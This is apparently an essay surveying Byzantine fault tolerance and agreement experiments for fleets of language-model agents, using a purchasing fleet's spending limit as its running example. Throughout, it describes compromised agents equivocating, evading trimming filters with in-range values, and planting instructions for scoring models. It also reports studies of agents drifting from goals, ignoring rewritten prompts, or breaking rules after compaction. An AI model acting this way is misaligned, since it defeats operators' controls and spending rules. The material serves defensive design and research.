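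All honest agents must also get the same result from the test. Suppose the rule is that the limit may not exceed the company's bank balance. An agent that looks up the balance at 9:00 may accept a proposal that another agent rejects after looking it up at 9:05, and the proposal may then fail to get enough votes. The proposal should therefore include a signed statement of the balance, so that every agent checks the limit against the same figure.

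### Trimming a single number

Some parts of a goal specification are numbers, and agents that propose different numbers can settle on a value in between. Suppose the operator lets the fleet set its own daily limit. The seven honest agents propose 9,000, 9,500, 10,000, 10,000, 10,500, 11,000 and 12,000 dollars, and the three compromised ones all propose 100,000. The plain average is 37,200 dollars, more than three times the highest honest proposal.

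Trimming prevents this. With f = 3, each agent sorts the ten proposals and discards the three highest and the three lowest. The remaining four are 10,000, 10,500, 11,000 and 12,000. The agent then takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest, which is 11,000.

The result always lies within the range of the honest proposals. A proposal above 12,000 could survive only if the three discarded from the top were at least as high. All four would then be above every honest proposal, so they would have to come from compromised agents, and there are only three of those.

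The attackers can still influence the result within that range. If they propose 0 instead of 100,000, the surviving proposals run from 9,000 to 10,000, and the midpoint falls to 9,500. By choosing their proposals, they can get any limit between 9,500 and 11,000. That is tolerable when the honest agents roughly agree, but if four of them want 5,000 and three want 20,000, the attackers can get any limit from 5,000 to 12,500. Anand and Pappas, who put a trimming filter around language-model agents, likewise note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

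So far, all honest agents have had the same ten proposals, which requires Byzantine broadcast. If the agents just send each other their numbers, a compromised agent can send 0 to one honest agent and 100,000 to another. One may then calculate 9,500 and the other 11,000. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) accepts a small difference like this and reduces it over several rounds. Approximate agreement requires the honest agents to end up within a chosen distance of each other.

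In a synchronous network, the fleet can do this by repeating the trimming step with the new numbers. Every honest agent's surviving range includes the middle honest proposal, so each round at least halves the spread. The spread starts at 3,000 dollars, falls to 1,500 or less after one round and is below one dollar after twelve. In an asynchronous network, a deterministic protocol can guarantee approximate agreement but not exact agreement. The asynchronous algorithm of Dolev and colleagues needed n ≥ 5f + 1, or sixteen agents for f = 3, and later work reduced this to 3f + 1.

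A difference of a few cents doesn't matter for spending, but it does if agents compare whole specifications. Suppose one agent ends with a limit of 10,300.40 and another with 10,300.60. Because their texts differ, the two agents couldn't approve a purchase together under He and Yu's rule that votes must refer to an identical policy. Rounding to the nearest dollar wouldn't help, because it gives 10,300 and 10,301. If the number is part of a shared text, the fleet needs exact agreement on it.

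### Several priorities at once

A goal specification may contain several numbers that have to fit together, such as the weights a purchasing agent gives to price, speed and quality. Agreeing on each weight separately can produce a combination that no honest agent would accept. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example with four agents, one of them compromised. The three honest agents start with these weights:

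| Agent | Price | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Each agent's weights add up to 1. If the fleet runs a separate agreement for each column, it may settle on 1/6 for each one. Each number is within the honest range for its column, but they add up to only 1/2.

Vaidya and Garg therefore treat each agent's numbers as one point in space and require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If every honest agent's numbers add up to 1, the numbers in the result do too.

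Exact agreement on d numbers in a synchronous network requires at least max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1) agents, where f is the number of compromised agents. With five priorities and two compromised agents, the two terms are 7 and 13, so the fleet needs at least 13 agents.

The proof starts with six agents, one of which may be compromised. Five of them each give a score of 1 to a different priority and 0 to the other four, and the sixth gives 0 to everything. The honest agents don't know who is compromised, so the result has to be in the convex hull of every group of five:

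- If the first agent is the compromised one, the others all score the first priority 0, so the result must too. The same argument applies to the other four priorities, so every score in the result must be 0.
- If the sixth agent is compromised, the remaining five each have scores that add up to 1, so the scores in the result must add up to 1 as well.

No result meets both requirements, so six agents can't tolerate one compromised agent. Twelve agents can't tolerate two compromised agents, by the same simulation argument as for the one-third bound.

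With 13 agents, the protocol has two steps:

1. Each agent sends its five scores to the others by Byzantine broadcast, so that all honest agents hold the same 13 points.
2. Each agent considers all 78 ways to leave out two of the 13. It looks for a point that lies in the convex hull of the remaining eleven in every case, and uses a fixed rule to choose if there are several.

At least one of the 78 groups contains only honest agents, so the chosen point is in the honest agents' convex hull. By a theorem of Helge Tverberg, any 13 points in five dimensions can be divided into three sets whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any two agents leaves at least one of these sets complete, so the shared point is also in the hull of the remaining eleven. A point in the hulls of all 78 groups therefore always exists.

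Finding the point is a linear programming problem, which Vaidya and Garg count as having 863 variables and 1,326 constraints. A computer can solve a problem of that size quickly, but the work grows fast with f. With five priorities and five compromised agents, the fleet needs 31 agents, and there are 169,911 groups to consider.

If the five weights must add up to 1, the fifth follows from the other four. The agents can discard any proposal that breaks this rule, so they are choosing a point in four dimensions, which requires 11 agents instead of 13. Vaidya and Garg show that approximate agreement in an asynchronous network requires (d + 2)f + 1 agents, or 15 for five independent scores. Mendes and Herlihy independently obtained similar results for approximate agreement.

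Compromised agents can still choose between honest opinions when the result stays inside the convex hull. Suppose the eleven honest agents in the fleet of 13 differ only on price, which six of them score 8 out of 10 and five score 2. If the fixed rule in step 2 is to take the median of the 13 scores, the two compromised agents decide the outcome. The fleet adopts 8 if they both report 8, but if they both report 2, seven of the 13 scores are 2 and the fleet adopts 2.

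The result may also be far from the honest average when there are many priorities. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) proves that a protocol whose results must stay in the honest convex hull can't guarantee an approximation ratio better than 2d for that average, where d is the number of priorities. With five priorities, that bound is 10. The paper proposes other validity conditions that permit a better approximation, but an operator who drops the convex hull requirement loses the guarantee that the resulting weights will still add up to 1.

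*Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) combines the convex hull with external validity. The result must lie in the hull of all proposals that pass a test, whoever made them. This is useful if the test is strict. But if the test only requires scores between 0 and 10, a compromised agent can make a valid proposal that gives 10 to price and 0 to everything else.

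Averaging doesn't work for choices without a midpoint, such as supplier lists or, in an example from Constantinescu and colleagues, candidates in an election. It also fails under a rule such as "sign with one supplier, never with both", because the average of the two permitted choices is half of each contract, which the rule forbids.

### Which rules a protocol can enforce

Civit and colleagues worked out which validity rules are possible under partial synchrony. They describe a rule as a table that lists the permitted results for every combination of honest agents and starting values. A rule is trivial if one result is permitted in every case, because the agents can then adopt it without exchanging messages.

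When at least a third of the agents may be compromised (n ≤ 3f), the only rules that can provably be achieved are trivial ones, which agents can satisfy without communicating. Choosing a weaker rule therefore doesn't help a fleet of nine with three compromised agents unless the rule is trivial.

With more than 3f agents, agreement under a rule is possible exactly when the rule meets what Civit and colleagues call the similarity condition. Suppose an agent in the fleet of ten has heard from seven agents, including itself, and the other three are silent. The silent agents may be compromised, or they may be honest but slow, in which case up to three of the seven may be compromised. The agent can't tell these cases apart and can't wait forever, so the condition requires a result that the rule permits in all of them and that the agents can compute.

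Strong unanimity passes this test. It requires a particular text only if all honest agents hold it, and at least four of the seven agents are honest. Two different texts can't each be held by four of the seven agents, so the rule never requires two results at once. Strong consensus fails if the seven agents hold seven different texts, because whichever text they choose might have come from a compromised agent.

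Civit and colleagues also give a general protocol, Universal, that enforces any validity rule that meets the condition. The agents agree on a list of starting values from n − f agents (seven here). Each agent then applies the same function to the list to find a result that the rule permits. An operator can therefore change the validity rule by replacing only that function.

In a synchronous network, all ten agents can announce their values, so the result only has to satisfy the rule for every group of at least seven agents on the list that might be the honest ones. Civit and Gilbert show that with signatures, this is the only requirement for a non-trivial rule. Without signatures, the fleet also needs n > 3f.

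Designers may not know in advance whether messages will arrive on time. Constantinescu and colleagues study protocols that must tolerate f_s compromised agents if the network is synchronous and f_a if it is asynchronous. With signatures, every non-trivial rule requires n > 2f_s + f_a. A fleet of ten could be built to tolerate four compromised agents when messages are on time and one when they are late. The requirement limits even weak validity, which signatures can protect in a synchronous network when nine of ten agents are compromised. If the protocol must also work when messages are late and no agent is compromised, it can tolerate only four compromised agents when messages are on time.

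### Exact wording or meaning

All of these rules depend on whether two agents hold "the same" value. That is clear for numbers and signed files, but for instructions in ordinary language it depends on how the agents compare them.

Protocols usually compare hashes. "Spend at most 10,000 dollars a day" and "Do not spend more than 10,000 dollars per day" have different hashes, and so do two copies of a sentence if one has an extra space at the end. An attacker can exploit this. Suppose seven honest agents each have a language model summarise the specification for their notes, producing seven different texts with the same meaning. If the agents later compare summaries and three compromised agents submit identical copies of a forgery, the forgery is the most common text. Strong unanimity doesn't protect the honest agents here, because it applies only when they all start with the same value.

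The simplest solution is for each agent to keep an unaltered copy of the original and use only that copy in the protocol. Ordinary code can remove harmless differences in spacing or number format before it computes the hash, if every agent uses the same code. Machine-readable rules, such as "daily_limit = 10000", leave less room for paraphrase.

The agents could instead compare texts by meaning. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu point out that ordinary external validity assumes a deterministic test, whereas a language model's judgement of meaning may vary between runs and may be wrong. A model might treat "at most 10,000 dollars a day" and "at most 10,000 dollars a day per supplier" as equivalent, although with ten approved suppliers the second permits 100,000 dollars a day. Models that share a lineage may all make this mistake.

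Matching texts by meaning can undermine agreement even when each judgement looks reasonable on its own. One honest agent may count four texts as equivalent and another only three, so they may disagree about whether a version has enough support. Small differences can also add up, so that a model may accept text A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, although A and C clearly differ. After grouping paraphrases, the agents still have to choose one to adopt, and a compromised agent may have written that one to contain a loophole.

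A model's judgement is safer as an addition to the hash check than as a replacement for it. The agents can require an exact match before they adopt a text, and use a model to warn the operator if the new version seems to change more than described. A false alarm takes up some of the operator's time. If the model misses a real change, the exact match still ensures that the agents adopt only a text that enough of them hold word for word.

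## Do language-model agents reach agreement in experiments?

The protocols described so far work only if honest agents carry out every step exactly. Several research groups have tested what happens when language models instead read the rules in a prompt and choose their own messages.

### Agreeing on a number without a protocol

In Berdoz and colleagues' game, each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent reads a summary of the previous round, proposes a number to all the others and gives a short public reason for it. The agents then vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. The game counts as a success only if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

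Only 41.6% of 600 games without an adversary succeeded, even though no agent had a reason to insist on a particular number. Agents running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of their games, and agents running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Many of the failed games ran out of time.

Agents running ordinary code could agree in one round of this game if each announced its number and all adopted the lowest. The Qwen3 agents had no such rule and were prompted to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. If four agents start with 7, 19, 30 and 42, there is no majority to join, and each has to guess where the others will move next.

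The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games when the prompt didn't mention adversaries. When the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, although none were, the rate fell to 59.1% and agreement took about twice as long.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a similar effect with larger models. Four agents each chose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If all four chose the stag, each earned 10 points; otherwise, those who chose it earned nothing. Choosing the hare always earned 3. Before choosing, each agent sent one word, which only its two neighbours could see. All four chose the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction and in 100% when it didn't. The prompt without the explanation also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference. The pattern held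 when the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead.

An operator may have good reasons to warn agents about other agents that have been hijacked, but if the model also has to negotiate agreement, the warning can make agreement less likely. A program that counts votes behaves the same whatever the model's prompt contains.

### Adding adversaries to the number game

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed games ended without a decision, and the honest agents rarely settled on a bad number. In the purchasing fleet, this would mean that version 8 never takes effect, not that the agents install a forgery.

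The rules of the game may have caused some of this stalling. The adversaries' prompt recommends voting to continue. If all four adversaries in a group of twelve agents do so, the game can stop only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' prompt also says that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which a single adversary can prevent forever. Elsewhere the prompt requires only the honest agents to match, but an honest agent can't tell which agents are honest. An agent running Castro and Liskov's protocol doesn't need to tell, because it only counts matching messages until it has enough.

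The success criterion is also stricter than it looks, because it requires strong consensus, as defined in the previous section, on one of 51 possible numbers. By Neiger's bound, no protocol can guarantee this with fewer than 52 agents if even one is an adversary. But the bound explains little of the failure, because the honest agents rarely chose invalid numbers.

### Do stronger models do better?

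Larger models do much better when there is no adversary. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. All agents in a group gave the same answer in every run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 69% of runs with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 67% with Llama 4 Scout. The task was easier than Berdoz and colleagues' game because there were only two options and agents that always answered 0 would pass.

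Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate still fell from 85% in small networks to nearly zero with 100 agents.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, offer an explanation for this kind of decline. In their simulations, agents hold one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees everyone else's opinion and picks its own again. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of picking the first opinion was close to

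P(m) = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2, and a model with β = 2 picks that opinion 69% of the time.

When all agents agree (m = 1), an agent choosing again still breaks away with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about 1.8% for β = 2. If every agent chooses once more, probably none breaks away in a group of ten, but about 18 do in a group of 1,000. Full agreement is therefore likely only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2 for a group of N agents, which is 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the largest group that can agree has about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo.

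The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so we probably can't infer much about them from Qwen3-8B's failures in a friendly group of four. But newer models have also often failed to agree in harder settings. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that groups of 36 agents running open-source models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), though the agents couldn't communicate in some of the games. GPT-5.6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, also failed in one setting without communication. Nobody seems to have rerun Berdoz and colleagues' game with a current frontier model, though the test would be useful and cost little.

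Strong models can also agree for the wrong reason. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) describes groups of agents discussing numerical facts, such as how much of the Earth's surface is water. One group that started at 15% and another that started at 90% both moved towards the true figure of about 71%. The effect varied between models. This drift helps when the question has a factual answer, but a spending limit is whatever the operator chose. Agents trying to reconstruct a lost limit might drift towards a figure that the model treats as normal, although none of them ever held it.

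### Trimming the numbers that the model reads

Anand and Pappas tested whether a small amount of code could get honest agents to agree in the number game. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with three billion parameters. The adversaries used the same model, with instructions to push the others apart, some towards 0 and some towards 50. The agents did not vote on when to stop. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds and counted as a success if all the honest agents held the same number at the end.

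With 15 honest agents, n ≥ 3f + 1 holds for up to seven adversaries, so a protocol that guarantees agreement exists in all those cases. The unaided agents often failed anyway, which is consistent with the theory because such a protocol can exist without a model coming up with it.

The researchers then added code that filters the proposals using the trimming rule from the previous section. With four adversaries, it removes eight of the 19 proposals and shows the model the other 11. The success rate rose to about 100% in a test with 30 games for each number of adversaries.

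They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is:

| Temperature | 2 adversaries, no filter | 2 adversaries, filter | 4 adversaries, no filter | 4 adversaries, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each percentage is rough because it comes from only ten games. Three tests of what looks like the same setting (two adversaries, a temperature of 0.5 and no filter) gave 10%, 30% and 40%. Even ten successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate of only about 72%. Still, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered games is too large and too consistent to be chance.

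Longer games didn't help the unfiltered agents. With six adversaries, they failed in every game, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

An operator rarely knows the number of compromised agents, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter for six adversaries when there were none, two or four. The filtered agents agreed in every game, while the unfiltered ones agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games respectively. The filter helped even when all the agents were honest, probably because it narrowed the range of numbers the models could choose from. Anand and Pappas didn't test the more dangerous mistake of setting f too low. If four adversaries all push upwards and the filter removes only the two highest numbers, two extreme proposals remain.

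The adversaries were also easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and proposed extreme numbers. Numbers inside the honest range could evade it. If the honest proposals lie between 20 and 30, for example, adversaries could propose 21 in one round and 29 in the next to keep the honest models changing their proposals.

This could work because the model still chooses the final number. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a paper on insider attacks, points out that the filter controls only the information an agent receives, so the agent can still propose a number outside the filtered range. A program that also calculated the final number would prevent this. In this game, every adversary had to send the same number to everyone, so the honest agents would all have the same list and could agree after one round by taking its median.

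### Picking the best answer

In other experiments, agents must agree on the answer to a question instead of a number. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with six malicious agents out of seven, far more than one third. Each agent gives its answer with a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence.

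In the simpler version, the score is the agent's own stated confidence, between 0 and 1. In the other, the score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. This classifier learned from examples labelled as correct or incorrect, so in effect it detects correct answers. With it, a fully connected group in which only one agent in seven (14.3%) first answered correctly reached 100% correct final answers on both maths and safety questions.

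But the "malicious" agents were just weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo next to an honest GPT-4o mini. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The weak models still often answered correctly. In the fully connected maths test with stated confidence, 49 of the 70 first answers were correct. The honest agent could have given at most ten of those, so the six malicious agents gave at least 39 correct answers out of 60.

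A real attacker would claim to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this with one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. When a fully connected group of seven used Zheng and colleagues' method, its majority vote was right on only 43% of 100 competition maths problems.

Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores the confidence that other agents report:

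1. Each agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score its own answer and those it received.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours it expects.
4. It reads the remaining answers and revises its own.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for six rounds, with agents sending their revised answers each time. The majority was then right on 80% of the same maths problems. Seven agents need 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question.

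The most relevant test for current models used four honest agents on GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries. On problems from HMMT, a student maths competition, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% under the older method. However, the four GPT-5.6-sol agents had answered every problem correctly before exchanging messages, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their initial answers.

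The comparison also favours Self-Anchored Consensus. The adversaries replayed wrong answers from a weak model and claimed full confidence, but that claim can mislead only a system that uses agents' stated confidence. An adversary designed for Self-Anchored Consensus might write a persuasive wrong solution, or hide instructions in it for the scoring model. The paper's stated limitations include testing only one scripted attack and using small groups of seven or nine agents.

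### Aggregating the scores with code

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Jo and Park, relies more on ordinary code. Worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. A program combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the individual scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

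On 100 exam questions, the system chose the right answer 71 times, compared with an estimated 64 for a system that needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Both estimates assume that voting would select the answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, since no votes were run for this comparison.

Their test of malicious evaluators used one question. Eight evaluators were honest, and the malicious ones gave full marks to a false answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six malicious evaluators out of 14, but failed with seven out of 15, although most of the evaluators were still honest.

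It probably failed despite an honest majority because of how the geometric median works. The seven false score sheets were identical while the honest ones varied, so the false sheets pulled harder on the result. With seven malicious evaluators, the simpler rule of taking the median total score would have withstood this attack, giving the best correct answer 66 out of 100 and the false one 39. Jo and Park warn that widely varying honest scores make the geometric median vulnerable.

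### Why success above one third contradicts no theorem

Several of these systems worked with more than a third of their agents compromised:

| Study | Compromised agents | What they did | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anand and Pappas | At least 9 of 24 | Pushed towards 0 or 50 | Honest agents hold the same number |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 7 | Answered with a weaker model | Correct answers |
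| Jo and Park | 6 of 14 evaluators | Gave false scores | Correct answer |
| *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* | 3 of 7 | Replayed wrong answers with full confidence | Correct answers |

The classical limit of f < n/3 concerns agreement between honest agents against the worst possible adversary. None of these experiments tested that, although Zheng and colleagues present their result as exceeding the limit.

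The adversaries had fewer powers than the theorem assumes. Anand and Pappas's adversaries couldn't equivocate, and Jo and Park assume a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation, along with signatures and a synchronous network. Under those conditions, agreement is possible in theory whenever fewer than half the agents are compromised. Six of 14 evaluators and nine of 24 agents are both below half.

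The questions also had answers that an agent could check. If six agents give a wrong answer to a maths problem and one gives the right answer with a clear proof, a capable model can recognise the proof and ignore the majority. The number of compromised agents then hardly matters, as is also the case when the operator signs a specification. Without a signature, however, an agent cannot work out by reasoning whether the operator set a limit of $10,000 or $100,000.

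Accuracy is a different goal from agreement. In the fully connected maths test of Self-Anchored Consensus, the stronger honest agents got 78% of their final answers right and the weaker honest agents got 34%, so a strong agent and a weak one must have given different answers to at least 44% of the problems, on average. The system did well on its own measure because the majority was usually right, but a fleet whose honest agents held different specifications that often would have failed to reach Byzantine agreement.

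Zheng and colleagues' test is an extreme case of this mismatch, because agreement is trivial when only one agent is honest. The one-third bound doesn't restrict how often such a group can answer maths questions correctly.

### Let ordinary code run the protocol

Berdoz and colleagues, like Anand and Pappas, gave their agents a goal and let them improvise, so these experiments don't show that language models are unable to follow an agreement protocol. A strong model might follow Castro and Liskov's protocol well if given step-by-step instructions.

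There is still no good reason to have a language model carry out the protocol. A change to the purchasing fleet's specification takes 180 messages under that protocol. If a model handled each message correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 16% of changes would involve at least one error. The protocol could tolerate mistakes by a few agents, but each agent that made one would reduce the number of compromised agents it could also tolerate. Ordinary code follows the same steps faster and more cheaply, and engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct.

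Agents built on better models also have difficulty with improvised coordination. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave coding tasks to teams of agents on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. When the agents divided the work among themselves, they ran into familiar problems of distributed computing, including conflicting changes and heavy communication.

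In the purchasing fleet, the program that handles each agent's signatures should therefore run the rest of the protocol too. The model is useful only when the input needs judgement, for example if the operator lets the fleet choose next month's spending limit. Each model proposes one number. The program checks that the number is in the permitted range, broadcasts it, trims the proposals and calculates the result. A hijacked model could still propose a bad limit, but it couldn't send different limits to different agents.

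Researchers have started to build such systems. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a protocol that uses quorums to coordinate reasoning models. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives an example in which two models discuss a medical diagnosis. Code controls who sends what and when, and an ordinary function selects the final result. A proof rules out deadlock, where each side waits forever for the other, but it doesn't guarantee that a call to a model will return. The program therefore needs a time limit for each call and a fixed response if time runs out, such as recording an abstention. In the spending-limit example, an agent whose model doesn't answer in time would submit no number but would still receive the other agents' numbers and calculate the same result as they do.

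## Does holding the right specification make an agent follow it?

Suppose all ten purchasing agents hold the text of version 7. A misaligned agent among them can store the text, report the correct hash, and still order 100,000 dollars' worth of printers. This violates none of the guarantees of Byzantine agreement, which don't cover how agents act on the text. A correct hash also doesn't prove that an agent still has the text, since the agent can delete the text and keep reporting the hash.

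Honest agents can overspend too. An agent's ordinary code can follow the protocol while the language model that makes the purchases drifts from its goal, forgets a rule or misreads one. A fleet with no compromised agents could therefore agree unanimously on version 7 and still break the spending limit every day.

### Drifting away from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in an agent that managed a simulated investment firm's portfolio for 30 quarters. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, set one goal, such as maximising profits. The agent then received emails and news articles favouring a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but containing no instruction to switch.

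The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to ignore the competing goal reduced drift significantly for every model. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

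Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the same 30 quarters. However, many of the models drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

Another of their tests is closer to a change of specification. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. No message announced the change, so an announcement might have helped. A fleet that installs version 8 should probably also start each model with a fresh history, so that weeks of purchases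 under version 7 don't outweigh the new text.

Drift also depends on whether a rule conflicts with something the model values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule in the system prompt. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over an extra security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 showed little drift in this experiment, but Haiku often broke a rule against anonymising data when the comments contained arguments for privacy.

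A dishonest supplier could exploit this by publishing a report claiming that every approved printer has a security flaw and that only its own model is safe. An agent that then bought from the supplier would break the rule for an apparently good reason, without having read any instruction to break it.

### Forgetting or misreading the text

Agents may also break rules when nobody is pressuring them to. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested 103 scenarios in which a user sets a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and later returns to the same task. After a long, harmless conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% when the latest request repeated the rule.

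Small risks add up over many purchases. If an agent has at least a probability ε of breaking a rule on each purchase, even when it has broken none so far, the probability of at least one violation in n purchases is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1% and 100 purchases, this lower bound is about 63%.

Shen and colleagues reduced violations by GPT-5.5 to zero in their tests by reminding the model of the relevant rule and having ordinary code check each action before it ran. Their system uses a language model to find the rules in the conversation, and that model could miss one. A fleet of purchasing agents with a signed, machine-readable limit could skip the search for rules.

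A rule can also disappear from what the model reads. When a conversation grows too long, the software around an agent often replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full rule was visible, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. They broke a rule against purchases above 100 dollars in nine of 21 runs (43%). In a check of five models, a judge found no violations when the summary kept the rule and a 38% violation rate when the summary dropped it.

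Chen used deliberately short summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules. The location of the rule mattered more than the length of the summary. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a stored memory. Copying the rule back after every compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens.

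An agent's program may hold version 7 of the specification and report its hash while the model works from a summary that omits the spending limit. The program should put the signed text into the system message for every model call. This adds little overhead and ensures that the model reads the agreed text.

Two models can still interpret the same specification differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full published model specification and asked whether answers complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Many disagreements came from different interpretations of the same principle.

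The researchers chose questions that set values against each other, so agreement on routine purchases should be higher. But version 7 doesn't specify whether a subsidiary of an approved supplier counts as approved, or whether an order placed on Monday and paid on Tuesday counts towards Monday's limit. Honest agents with identical texts could answer these questions differently.

### Why the agents can't simply run as identical copies

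Agreeing on the specification's text doesn't determine what agents do with it, so the fleet could also vote on their actions. It would need to vote only on those with outside consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, had outside consequences. Having seven models check every action would take 686 extra model calls, while checking only those two would take 14.

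The traditional way to protect actions is state machine replication, in which every honest machine carries out the same commands in the same order. Castro and Liskov's protocol uses this method. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* reviews it for both Byzantine faults and machines that simply stop.

The order of commands matters even for a simple budget. Suppose 10,000 dollars remain and two commands arrive, "spend 8,000" and "spend 5,000". A copy that processes the 8,000 first accepts it and refuses the 5,000, while a copy that processes the 5,000 first accepts only that one. If all honest copies process the commands in the same order, they end with the same balance.

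The copies must also be deterministic, or the same commands could leave them in different states. A budget program is deterministic, but a language model told to "buy 40 printers" usually isn't. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each find a full disk. One proposes deleting temporary files and the other clearing a cache. Both proposals may be right, but a protocol that compares results would treat them as a disagreement.

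Part of the variation comes from sampling, in which a model picks each token at random from the likely ones. Setting the temperature to 0 makes it always pick the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

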